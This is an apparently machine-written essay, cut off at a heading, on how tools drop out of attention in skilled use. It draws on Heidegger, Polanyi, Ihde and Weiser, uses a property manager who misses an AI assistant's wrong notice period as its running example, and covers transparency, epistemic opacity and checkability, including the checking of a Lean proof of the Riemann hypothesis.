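# AI That Goes Unnoticed in Use and the User's Need to Check It

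## How tools drop out of attention in skilled use

Transparency-in-use means that a tool's user attends to the task and not to the tool. A practised driver, for example, thinks about the junction ahead and not about the clutch. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study lived experience, described this in the first half of the twentieth century, using hammers and walking canes as examples. Interface designers later adopted it as a mark of good design, and some philosophers of mind treat it as a sign that a tool has become part of its user's mind. It has become a practical concern now that AI systems draft, summarise and answer questions inside everyday software, because an AI assistant, unlike a hammer, can be wrong about the world.

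A property manager might use an AI assistant in the office mail program to answer tenants' messages. In the first week, the manager checks every draft against the lease. By the third month, the drafts have been good for so long that the manager is thinking about the tenant with the cold flat and when the plumber can come. The manager glances at each draft, changes a word and sends it. One afternoon, a draft promises the tenant one day's notice before the plumber's visit, but the lease requires two. The sentence is polite, grammatical and of the usual length, so the manager doesn't notice the mistake and sends the message.

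Does an assistant become harder to question, check or correct because its user stops noticing it? The manager could have missed the error out of haste or from not knowing the lease, and neither has much to do with how noticeable the assistant is. To separate these explanations, we need a clearer idea of what it means for a tool to go unnoticed and what usually makes its user notice it again.

### The hammer and the cane

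Most later discussion starts from *Being and Time* (1927), in which Martin Heidegger distinguished three ways of encountering equipment. When a carpenter is driving nails without trouble, the hammer is *ready-to-hand*. The carpenter thinks about the thing being built, not about the hammer's size, shape or colour. If the hammer turns out to be too heavy, or the board has a knot in the wrong place, the hammer becomes *unready-to-hand*. The carpenter is still using it but now has to attend to it as an obstacle to the work. If the carpenter stops using the hammer and considers it as an object with properties such as weight and colour, it is *present-at-hand*.

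Heidegger gave the ready-to-hand priority. He thought that most of our dealings with things are of this kind, and that hammering reveals what a hammer is better than staring at it does. He did not think the absorbed carpenter is oblivious, because skilled handling, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger*, "has its own kind of sight", which guides the hand. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) adds that the nails, the workbench and the carpenter's interface with the tool drop out of awareness along with the hammer, leaving only the hammering in experience.

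The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty supplied the other standard example in 1945. A blind person who is adept with a cane perceives the kerb at its far end, not the cane itself. Merleau-Ponty explained this with the bodily schema, his term for the working unity of the senses and movement, which habit can enlarge to include a hat, a car or a stick. Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand, in *Bee-ing In the World*, stress how broad the idea is. On Merleau-Ponty's account, using a tool is a special case of something the body does all the time. He compared even the gaze to the blind person's stick, as a natural instrument that gets more or less from things depending on how it moves over them.

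People act *through* a hammer to change the world but perceive the world *through* a cane, and this difference matters for AI. Wheeler makes the distinction and extends it with research on sensory substitution, which Paul Bach-y-Rita began in the 1960s. In one version, people blind from birth wear a camera on the head or shoulder, and its images drive an array of small vibrators against the back, abdomen or thigh. After adapting for a short time, those who control the camera themselves can judge the number, size and position of objects at a distance and reach out to pick them up. They do not normally feel the buzzing on their skin. Some can feel it again if they deliberately try, but they then stop experiencing the objects.

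A carpenter who strikes badly can see the bent nail without using the hammer, but someone feeling for a kerb with a cane may have no other source of information about it. The property manager uses the AI assistant both to act, by sending letters, and to learn what the lease says. If the assistant gets the lease wrong, the mistake looks to the manager like a fact about the lease.

### Unattended but still felt

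In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described how someone driving a nail attends to the nail and feels the hammer's head strike it. The person also feels the handle press against the palm and fingers, and relies on that feeling to guide the next stroke while attending to the nail. Polanyi called the awareness of the nail *focal* and the awareness of the palm *subsidiary*. His description is more careful than the common claim that the tool "disappears" or becomes "invisible", which is stronger than the examples require.

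Polanyi held that a person cannot have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. A pianist who shifts attention from the music to their finger movements becomes confused and may have to stop. The sensory-substitution users who lose sight of the room when they attend to their skin fit this pattern. But the distinction also shows that a skilled user may still get information from a tool without attending to it. A carpenter can sense a hammer head loosening well before thinking about the hammer.

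Andrada's *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition* raises a different objection to the usual account, in which skill leads to automaticity and automaticity to a lack of attention. That account gets much of its authority from the model of expertise that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1986, in which conscious monitoring matters little except when a person is learning or circumstances are abnormal. Andrada replies that a growing literature finds a place for thought and attention in expert performance. Attention can also be effortless, so a person who finds something easy may still be attending to it. People also differ in how they experience their own bodies and devices, which makes any single description of the skilled user suspect.

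This is consistent with the ordinary observation that hammers and canes drop out of a skilled user's attention. But three months of practice do not by themselves establish that the property manager has stopped paying attention to the assistant, and two managers with the same practice may differ in how much they attend to it.

### Four relations to technology

An AI assistant is not held in the hand like a hammer or a cane. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), the American philosopher Don Ihde offered a broader scheme that sorts technologies by their place between a person and the world.

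In an *embodiment* relation, a person experiences the world through the device. Someone wearing glasses sees the street, not the lenses. In a *hermeneutic* relation, the person reads the device. Someone indoors who sees a thermometer at minus five knows that it is cold outside without feeling the cold. In an *alterity* relation, the person deals with the device itself as something like another being, as a child may with a toy robot. In a *background* relation, the device shapes a person's surroundings without anyone dealing with it, as when central heating switches itself on and off.

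Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbots invite the alterity relation. Ihde calls the machine in this relation a "quasi-other", more than an object but less than an animal or a person. Heersmink and colleagues say the conversation encourages this relation because ChatGPT's replies appear bit by bit as though someone were typing, the system uses the word "I", and the user can ask a follow-up question or dispute an answer. They add that some users do not anthropomorphise these systems at all, while others credit them with a conscious mind.

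A chatbot can go unnoticed in some uses even though a quasi-other hardly does, because the same system can stand in several of Ihde's relations to one person in a single morning. When the property manager types a question to the assistant and argues with the reply, the assistant is a quasi-other. If the software also sorts incoming messages overnight, it has become part of the background. And when the manager reads a draft to find out what the lease provides, the manager is using it as one uses a thermometer to find out the temperature.

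"Unnoticed" therefore covers more than one thing. People who wear glasses look through them, and people in a heated room do not look at the boiler. The thermometer is a less obvious case, since nobody can read it without looking at it. As it becomes familiar, the reader stops thinking of it as an instrument that might be off by ten degrees and goes straight from the number to the weather. A fluent draft from an assistant seems closest to this, because the manager sees the words but no longer thinks of the assistant as their source.

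### The experiment with the faulty mouse

For most of its history, the case for Heidegger's description rested on readers recognising their own experience in it, and not all readers do. In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) set out to test one part of the description in the laboratory, the change Heidegger expected when a tool in smooth use begins to malfunction.

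Six undergraduates took part in their first experiment. Each played a video game in which a green dot followed the computer mouse and a blue dot, the target, fled from the green one. The player had to keep the target near the centre of an oval pen. Roughly thirty times a second the program moved the target by the rule

t(n+1) = t(n) + a·[t(n) − p(n+1)] + b·η

where t is the target's position, p the pointer's position, a and b constants that the experimenters had tuned in pilot trials, and η random noise. The further the target already is from the pointer, the faster it moves away. The game therefore resembles balancing a pole on a fingertip, in that the player can never settle the target and has to keep correcting. While they played, the students also counted backwards aloud by threes.

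About halfway through each sixty-second trial, the program disturbed the link between mouse and pointer for three seconds, making the pointer jump around its correct position. The experimenters chose the size of the disturbance so that steering became hard but not impossible. This fits Heidegger's middle category, in which a tool is giving trouble but is still in use.

A motion-tracking system recorded the position of a marker on the player's finger. The experimenters computed acceleration from the sideways movement, since a player has to push the mouse to correct the pointer's course. They then applied detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures how much the fluctuations in a series depend on earlier ones. The analyst turns the series into a running total, cuts the total into windows of n samples, fits a straight line inside each window and calculates F(n), the typical distance between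 the total and the lines. Repeating this with longer windows shows how F grows. If F(n) is proportional to n^α, the exponent α measures this dependence. At α = 0.5 each fluctuation is independent of those before it, which is white noise. Values above 0.5 mean that fluctuations tend to persist, and α = 1 is the "pink" or 1/f noise that researchers have reported in many cognitive tasks.

Before the disturbance, α was clearly above 0.5. It fell significantly while the mouse malfunctioned, though it stayed just above the white-noise level, and it recovered afterwards.

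A second experiment tested for a change in attention. Thirteen students at another college each played one trial with a six-second disturbance while counting down from 400. The experimenters excluded four, two for losing the target off the screen and two for forgetting to resume counting after the disturbance. The other nine counted more slowly while the mouse was faulty and returned to their earlier pace once it worked again.

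Dotov and colleagues interpreted the movement result by distinguishing two kinds of system. In an *interaction-dominant* system, the parts continually alter one another's behaviour, so no part has a fixed job. In a *component-dominant* system, each module does its own work and passes on the results. If 1/f noise is a signature of interaction dominance, then finding it where the hand meets the mouse suggests that player and mouse were working as one system, and the drop in α suggests that the mouse had partly stopped being part of that system. They also counted this as support for the extended mind hypothesis, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind.

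### What hand movements can show about experience

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the noise to the kind of system that produced it. A year later, the original team conceded in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality* (Nie, Dotov and Chemero, 2011) that component-dominant systems can also produce 1/f-like noise. They reanalysed the first experiment's data for multifractality, which they regarded as better evidence of interaction. A series is multifractal if describing it takes a range of scaling exponents rather than one. The average width of that range fell from 0.236 before the disturbance to 0.202 during it, as they had predicted, but it remained low, at 0.199, after the mouse was working normally again.

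They had not predicted that, and suggested that the disturbance had tired the players. This is possible but awkward, because if the width of the range tracks whether a tool is ready-to-hand, the mouse remained unready for the rest of the trial, even though the other group's counting had already recovered by then. The reanalysis found no effect of trial number, which counts against fatigue building up over the six trials. But "after" always followed "before" within a trial, and every scored trial contained a disturbance, so a decline over each minute would look much like an effect of the disturbance.

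Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues dispute the interpretation altogether. They argue that a player with a faulty mouse makes movements that explore the fault or try to fix it, so the interaction changes in kind rather than being lost. In their own experiment, ten students in a virtual-reality headset followed a buzzing "bee" with their gaze, first by sight and sound, then by sound alone, then with no information about its direction. The average exponent for the error between gaze and bee rose from about 0.33 to 0.52 and then to 0.68 as information was removed. These figures aren't directly comparable with the mouse results, which describe hand acceleration, but they do show that such exponents shift when a task becomes harder to control, even when there is no hand tool to malfunction. A drop in α alone is therefore poor evidence that a tool has changed its status for the user.

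In a larger study, *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022) had 74 students play a herding game with three "sheep". Thirty-eight used a mouse, and thirty-six used their bare hand, which cameras tracked. Unlike the 2010 test, this one involved no malfunction. Nearly every recording, 97 per cent with the hand and 98 per cent with the mouse, showed the kind of multifractality that the researchers associate with a unified system. Yet the range of exponents was wider with the mouse. Pratviel and colleagues suggest that the larger system of person plus mouse has richer interactions. Whatever the reason, the width of the range cannot be a simple measure of how far something has become like part of the body, since the hand is part of the body and had the narrower range.

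The counting result is closer to a measure of experience, but it is still indirect. A jumping pointer makes the game harder, and a harder game could slow anyone's counting even if the player's attention went to the fleeing target and never to the mouse. Dotov and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested attention only indirectly and that other explanations were possible. *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by members of the same group, provides slightly stronger evidence. It used a greater disturbance, meant to push the tool all the way to Heidegger's third mode. Players steered worse but remembered more of the features that were irrelevant to the task, and the result held in a second experiment. Difficulty alone can't easily explain better memory for irrelevant features, which suggests that attention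 had spread beyond the task. Physiological measures showed that the change can occur without a stress response, so alarm doesn't fully explain it.

*Measuring Readiness-to-Hand through Differences in Attention to the Task* (Alzayat, Hancock and Nacenta, 2017) compares attention to the task with attention to the tool, which seems the more promising approach. The herding experiments give reasonable evidence that a malfunction reorganises both movement and attention. They give much less evidence about the periods when the mouse works smoothly, because the player's hand and counting could be steady whether the mouse has vanished from awareness or the player still feels it in Polanyi's subsidiary way.

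### Breakdown

A *breakdown* is a disturbance in use that brings the tool back to the user's attention. Heidegger described three forms, all of which the property manager can encounter. Equipment can be damaged or unsuitable, as when the assistant returns a garbled draft. It can be missing, as when the service is down and the reply window is empty. Or it can stand in the way, as when a suggestion box covers the line the manager is typing. In all three cases, things tend to lose their readiness-to-hand. According to the translators' notes to the English edition, only a missing item leaves the remaining equipment "just present-at-hand and no more". Without nails, for example, the hammer is a lump of wood and steel.

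A tool usually returns to a user's attention when it breaks down, because noticing a breakdown takes no decision. Users can also notice a tool that is working, but this depends on their effort or habits. Some users of sensory-substitution devices can attend to the vibrations at will, and if Andrada is right, many skilled people monitor their tools while all is going well.

A fault draws attention to the tool only if it disturbs something. In the herding game this happened at once, because the player could feel where the hand had gone and see that the pointer had gone elsewhere. The wrong notice period in the manager's draft is a silent failure, an error that disturbs nothing in use. The draft was not garbled, missing or in the way, and the manager had nothing to compare it with without opening the lease.

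## Seeing through a tool, seeing into it, and checking what it says

The property manager's missed error might prompt a request for a more transparent assistant, but "transparent" has two almost opposite meanings in writing about technology. Philosophers who call a blind person's cane transparent mean that its user does not notice it. Regulators who call for transparent AI want people to be able to look inside it. The European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven key requirements in its 2019 guidelines but, as Andrada, Clowes and Smart observe in *Varieties of Transparency* (2022), did not define the word further. The manager needed a way to find out that one day's notice was wrong, and neither meaning covers that.

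### Two meanings of transparency

Andrada and colleagues describe transparency-in-use as seeing *through* a device to the task. *Reflective transparency* means seeing *into* a device. A system has it to the extent that people can find out about its makeup, workings or effects, and so deliberate about them.

They divide reflective transparency into three subtypes. *Information transparency* means disclosing facts about a system, such as its algorithms and training data, usually so that someone can judge whether it is fair, safe or effective. A regulator and an ordinary user may need different facts. *Material transparency* concerns the physical side of a system, including its hardware, its energy use, the mines that supply its metals and the people who build and maintain it. *Transformational transparency* concerns how a system changes its user. For example, long reliance on satellite navigation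 can alter a person's ability to find their way, and most users have no access to evidence of this.

These subtypes can vary independently. For example, the maker could publish every document in the training data but keep the assistant's electricity consumption secret. Information transparency looks the most relevant to the wrong notice period, because the manager might have taken more care after learning that the assistant had never opened the lease. Transformational transparency also matters, though less obviously, because the manager may not realise how far the habit of checking drafts has lapsed.

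Andrada and colleagues hold that both main kinds of transparency depend on the person as well as the technology, and that both come in degrees. A practised typist looks through a keyboard that a beginner has to search for each letter. An engineer at the company that trained the assistant can see more of its workings than the manager can. They also distinguish transparency in principle from transparency in practice. A neural network's computation may be fully explicable in principle, if only to a mind greater than ours, even though its designers cannot say how it arrives at a given output. They argue that transparency in practice is what matters for the ethics of AI. That seems right for the manager too, since an explanation that no human could follow would not help in correcting a letter.

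### Operating a device and reading it

A carpenter only has to handle a hammer well, but someone using a thermometer also has to read it. In *Mind and Artifact* (2012), the philosopher Richard Heersmink called ease of handling procedural transparency and ease of reading representational transparency. He defined both more fully in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (2015), where he called representational transparency "informational transparency". Andrada and colleagues keep the older name to avoid confusion with information transparency, which is about disclosure.

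*Procedural transparency* is the effortlessness, and the lack of conscious attention, with which a person operates a device. Newcomers to the abacus have to think about what they are doing with the beads, and practised users do not. *Representational transparency* is the effortlessness with which a person interprets what the device displays. To explain what it depends on, Heersmink uses a division of signs from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

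- An *icon* resembles its target. Almost anyone can read a photograph, although a brain scan also resembles its target and takes training to interpret.
- An *index* has a causal connection with its target. Most people understand why a weathervane points as it does, and fewer understand a voltmeter. Hardly anyone but a molecular biologist can interpret the pattern that proteins leave in a laboratory gel.
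- A *symbol*, such as a word or a numeral, has its meaning by convention. English is therefore transparent to people who speak it and opaque to people who do not.

Heersmink's account of indices is open to question. On this account, an index is more transparent the better a person understands its causal connection with the target, so seeing into an instrument would be part of reading it. But an apprentice electrician who understands little about electricity can read "230" on a voltmeter and act on it correctly, because the digits are symbols and the apprentice needs only to know the convention.

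An AI assistant's drafts also consist of symbols. A manager who reads English can understand a sentence without knowing how the assistant produced it. As Heersmink and colleagues note, most chatbot replies are easy to read, and users can ask for simpler wording when a reply is not. The controls are little more than a text box and a scroll bar, which soon become familiar. A literate adult can therefore learn to read and use an assistant with ease much sooner than an abacus.

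Andrada and colleagues count procedural and representational transparency as two forms of transparency-in-use. This classification fits a familiar thermometer, but something can be easy to read and still hold the reader's attention. A high-voltage warning sign is as easy to read as any sentence in the manager's drafts, and its designers want people to notice it.

### Four combinations

Wheeler separates transparency-in-use from being open to understanding with a *double dissociation*, meaning that each can occur without the other. Users may completely understand a broken device, but they will notice it because it is broken. Conversely, a device may work so smoothly that nobody notices it, even though its inner workings are impossible to understand. Raising one property might still tend to lower the other.

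| | High reflective transparency | Low reflective transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **High transparency-in-use** | A sound hammer. The carpenter thinks about the joint, and can see at any time how the head and handle fit together. | The mail assistant in its third month. The manager thinks about the tenant, and cannot find out why a draft promises one day's notice. |
| **Low transparency-in-use** | A bicycle with a slipping chain. The rider feels every slip, and can see the worn sprocket that causes it. | A heating controller that shows only "E4". The manager has to try one button after another, and nobody in the building knows what the code means. |

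Some assistants now list the files they have opened or display a summary of their reasoning, which gives them somewhat more reflective transparency than the table indicates. Facebook's EdgeRank, an older algorithm for choosing which posts a user sees, has the same profile. Andrada and colleagues point out that friends' posts simply appear, and the user can do little to learn why or to change the selection. They suggest that some industrial decision-support systems have the opposite profile, being open to inspection but awkward to use. A system that is both awkward and opaque can still be useful, but they warn that it is especially hard to control when it goes wrong.

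Practice changes a user's position on only one of the two scales. After three months of using an assistant through a text box, users may hardly notice it, but they won't have learned from this how a neural network produces a sentence.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science have a stricter notion of what it is to lack insight into a process. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not then know every element of it that is epistemically relevant. In a mathematical proof, for instance, the relevant elements are the steps that a reader needs in order to justify the theorem, and one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. If E is the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is the set of things X knows at t, the process is opaque to X at t when

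E ⊈ K(X, t)

A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible for it ever to know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

The AI assistant is epistemically opaque to the manager and also low in reflective transparency, but the two descriptions differ in scope. Reflective transparency covers energy consumption and changes in users' habits, which don't count towards epistemic opacity because they have no bearing on whether a simulation's result is justified. Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity is also stricter, since a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, whereas reflective transparency comes in degrees. Humphreys allows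 that one could define partial opacity, and San Pedro (2020) defends a graded version in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, which would bring the two ideas closer together.

If the assistant's maker published every number in the underlying model, information transparency would rise sharply, but the process would stay opaque because nobody could follow the billions of multiplications behind one sentence. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, explain such cases by dividing knowledge of the steps into *access* and *surveyability*. A person may lack access to the steps, or may have them all but be unable to survey them, meaning check them in the time available. Someone who knows a computer's basic circuits can justify every step of a machine-code program that prints "hello world", but would run out of time with a much larger program.

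Philosophers disagree about where the opacity comes from. Durán and Formanek report that Julian Newman blames it on poor software engineering and thinks that well-structured programs would avoid it. They reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide lower-level details that are inessential to the design. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from people's limitations. If he is right, better training for users would not remove that opacity.

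### Testing a result without following its steps

*Checkability* is the degree to which someone can test a given output for correctness, whether or not anyone understands how the system produced it. If a pocket calculator shows 408 for 17 × 24, its owner may know nothing about the circuits but can check the answer by working out that 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 = 480 − 72 = 408. Heersmink points out that a person using pen and paper does most of the computing, a person using an abacus does some of it, and a person using a calculator only supplies the input. These differences affect how much of the process the person can follow, but not how easily they can test the answer.

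Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. This isn't true of every answer. The manager can check the assistant's claim that clause 14 of the lease requires two days' notice by reading clause 14, but may have to read the whole lease to check a claim that nothing in it forbids a dog. The assistant's workings are equally hidden in both cases, so checkability is a property of each output rather than of the system as a whole.

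It also depends on what people know and what sources they can consult. When Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, it gave a date in the nineteenth century. Readers who knew that Leonardo died in 1519 would have seen the mistake at once. For many others it was a silent failure, because they had no reason to doubt the date. Almost any of them could have checked it in seconds, since the first ten results of a web search all gave the correct date.

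### Seventeen million lines of proof

An extreme case of checking without understanding comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. McBurnett notes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no one has read the whole proof.

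The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out earlier that month in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. The questions were whether the formal statement matches what people mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other, and whether the proof is valid.

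Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the proof's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several programs by different developers checked the exported proof for validity. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend on only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

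This kind of checking depends on the checker being correct. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that must approve every proof, had bugs, and Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) how powerful AI models helped expose a spate of them that year. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it alongside other checkers, so an undetected bug in any one program would not have been enough to let a bad proof through.

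A proof checker cannot establish that a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless formal version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would. Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026, and found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. People had little of this checking to do for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was already in Mathlib. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

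Alpöge's proof is correct, but it is epistemically opaque to every mathematician. In Durán and Formanek's terms, mathematicians have access to every step, but nobody can survey the whole. Torres writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but its second version still reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

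The checks also did not examine how Claude found the argument. Nobody needed to understand the model's search, because the finished proof contained everything needed to test it. The manager has to check the draft against the lease because the draft alone does not contain enough to test it.

### Explanations that leave the answer open

Users can also learn a lot about how a system works without learning whether a particular answer is right. Heersmink and colleagues observe that anyone interested can find videos and popular articles on the principles of large language models, which predict the next word from statistical patterns in text. That explanation applies equally to a reply that gives the right date for the Mona Lisa and one that gives the wrong date, so users can't use it to tell them apart.

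A more specific explanation would be more useful. Suppose an engineer could show that the assistant wrote "one day" because most leases in its training data allow one day's notice. The manager would then have good reason to doubt the draft, but would still have to open this lease, since it might also allow one day. Asking the system for its sources may not help either. In August 2023, Heersmink and colleagues asked Google's chatbot Bard where its summary of a book had come from, and it mentioned online articles and essays. When they asked which ones, it replied that it could not assist. A list of titles would also have needed checking, since both Bard and ChatGPT had invented academic references in the same series of tests.

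Understanding how a tool works helps more with checking it when the tool is simple. Someone who knows how a thermometer works also knows that it will read too high in direct sunlight. Similarly, someone who can follow every step of a calculation and trusts the figures that went into it can check the result by going through the steps. But there are other ways to check a result, as the examples of the calculator and the Lean proof show.

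### Which properties conflict

Andrada and colleagues doubt that a technology can have high degrees of both transparency-in-use and reflective transparency at once, but a hammer seems to have both, at least if we ignore where its steel came from. Reflective transparency depends on what people *can* find out about a tool, so a hammer keeps it even while a carpenter thinks only about the joint. The carpenter just cannot study the hammer and stay absorbed in hammering at the same moment. Similarly, drivers using the navigation program that Andrada and colleagues discuss need a display that does not distract them from the road, but while planning the trip they may want to know why the program recommends one route and to change how it selects routes. The conflict is over what to show at a given moment, so the program can meet both needs at different times.

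Transparency-in-use and checkability are different but compatible, and a calculator has plenty of both. Checking a draft interrupts the manager's letter-writing, but the manager checks it against the lease and need not study the assistant. Definitions cannot settle whether people keep scrutinizing an assistant they have stopped noticing, because that depends on what people do.

Reflective transparency and checkability are also distinct, but they can support each other. For example, a manager who can see that the assistant never opened the lease knows which sentences to check first.

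Representational transparency and checkability can conflict, as they do in the Lean proof. Writing every step in a formal language let computers check the argument but made it almost unreadable. The manager's draft takes seconds to read, though no proof checker can certify it. The conflict is only partial even in Lean, because a specialist can read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and know exactly what the 17 million lines prove.

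## Why designers want technology to go unnoticed

Designers wanted software to stay out of the way long before it could draft letters, because it kept pulling people away from their work. *Articulating the Experience of Transparency* (Holtzblatt, Jones and Good, 1988) drew on two years of field research with people using software in their workplaces. One man produced data sheets for integrated circuits with a publishing system that split the job into text, graphics and layout. To make major changes to the text while laying out a page, he had to go through a series of steps that had nothing to do with circuits: leave the program, wait for a text editor to open, make the changes, go back, erase the old text and import the new file.

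Holtzblatt and colleagues, who worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, called an interface transparent when its users stayed in the flow of their work. They were looking for concepts that would help designers, and did not measure how much time or accuracy users lost when their flow was disrupted. Their interviews suggest that users can notice their tools and still stay in the flow. One man praised software with immediate feedback because it let him develop a rhythm, which made him feel coordinated and in control, and he said he sometimes just liked the sound of the clicks.

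### Heidegger in the office

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, had already given designers a theory of such disruptions in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). They adopted Heidegger's account of equipment and argued that designers should understand what makes a tool ready-to-hand and anticipate breakdowns in its use.

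Winograd and Flores thought this counted against programs that imitate human abilities. People understand one another against a background of assumptions that nobody can spell out completely, but a program has only the part of that background that its programmers put into it. They therefore expected such programs to break down in ways that users would find irregular and incomprehensible. The property manager's draft did lack some background, the terms of this particular lease, but contrary to this expectation, nothing about it seemed irregular.

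Their own example of good design, an office messaging program called the Coordinator, shows how hard the principle is to follow. They based it on a theory of what people do with words, such as making requests and promises, and users had to think about which of these they were doing. In ordinary conversation, people rarely notice this unless something goes wrong.

### Weiser's disappearing computers

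Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), gave the best-known statement of this aim in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991). He argued that technologies disappear because of human psychology, since people stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough. Someone who glances at a street sign, for example, takes in the name without noticing that they are reading. Weiser thought Heidegger's "ready-to-hand" and Polanyi's "tacit dimension" named the same phenomenon, and argued that it frees people to think about new goals.

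His other main example, the electric motor, works differently. Around 1900, a typical factory drove all its machines from a single engine, through shafts and pulleys. Once electric motors became small and cheap, manufacturers could give each tool its own motor and later put many motors into one machine. Weiser found 22 motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnetic switches and actuators) in one car's shop manual. A driver paying careful attention might be able to tell when a motor came on, but Weiser saw no point in doing so.

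Practised readers don't notice the letters on a page, though they can look at them at any moment. Drivers don't notice the motor that locks the car because the manufacturer put it inside the door. An AI assistant can go unnoticed for both reasons. The manager has become skilled at reading its drafts, while its maker has hidden the steps that produce them.

Weiser imagined hundreds of small computers in every room. His colleagues were already wearing badges that broadcast their identity, so that computers could forward telephone calls to wherever they were in the building and fill in their appointment diaries. If several people with badges spent time in the same room, the diary would record a meeting and list whatever files were open on the room's display as its subject. Weiser stressed that none of this required artificial intelligence, but the subject was still a guess, and a file left open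 by an earlier group would produce a wrong entry that looked like any other.

### Weiser's case against assistants

Weiser (1993), in *The World is Not a Desktop*, defined an invisible tool as one that does not intrude on its user's consciousness, such as eyeglasses or a blind man's cane. He rejected "intelligent agents" because a computer that he had to talk to, command or have a relationship with would be too much the centre of attention. Weiser (1996), in *Open House*, recalled debating the idea with Nicholas Negroponte at the MIT Media Lab, where an actor dressed as a butler played the agent. The butler was fun up to a point, but also distracting and intrusive.

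Elsewhere he compared two ways of lifting a heavy object: calling in a strong assistant, or being made effortlessly stronger and lifting it oneself. He thought both had their place, but his own research aimed at the second. Sloan (2025), in *Eyeballs, not assistants*, used a slide from Weiser's 1992 talk to criticise the current enthusiasm for AI agents. The slide recommended making computers more like eyeballs and hands, which people use without being aware of them.

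The manager's mail assistant is as inconspicuous as a stronger arm, so Weiser's complaint about the butler doesn't apply to it. But someone with a stronger arm still chooses where to put the object down, whereas the assistant, not the manager, promised one day's notice.

### Calm technology

Weiser and his PARC colleague John Seely Brown (1995) developed a more exact idea than invisibility. They used *periphery* for what people are attuned to without attending to it explicitly. A driver usually attends to the road or a passenger, not the engine, but notices an unusual engine noise at once, and so must have been attuned to the engine all along.

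*Calm technology* moves easily from the periphery of attention to the centre and back. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996) gives two reasons for wanting this. People can keep track of many more things if most of them stay in the periphery, and they can take control of something by bringing it to the centre. For example, awkward sentences may tire readers who don't know what is wrong. Once readers notice the sentences, they can look for a better book or carry on knowing the cause.

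Their favourite device was the Dangling String, made by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. It was an eight-foot length of plastic hanging from a small motor in a ceiling. The motor was wired to a nearby network cable, so passing data made the string twitch. The string twitched every few seconds when the network was quiet and whirled noisily when it was busy. People in the surrounding offices could tell how busy the network was without looking at a screen.

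Weiser and Brown also insisted that the individual must control what moves to the centre of their attention. They preferred an office with a window onto the hallway to an open-plan one. Someone behind the window can notice a colleague looking in for the third time and decide whether to respond. In an open-plan office, it would be rude to ignore a person hovering beside the desk.

Calm technology therefore depends on a perceptible cue in the periphery that changes when something important changes, as the sound of an engine does. The manager's assistant is quiet but provides no such cue, because a draft that promises one day's notice reads as smoothly as one that promises two. A dangling string would not solve this problem, because it shows only how much data is passing and would whirl just as fast if every file were corrupt.

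### Norman's fuel gauge

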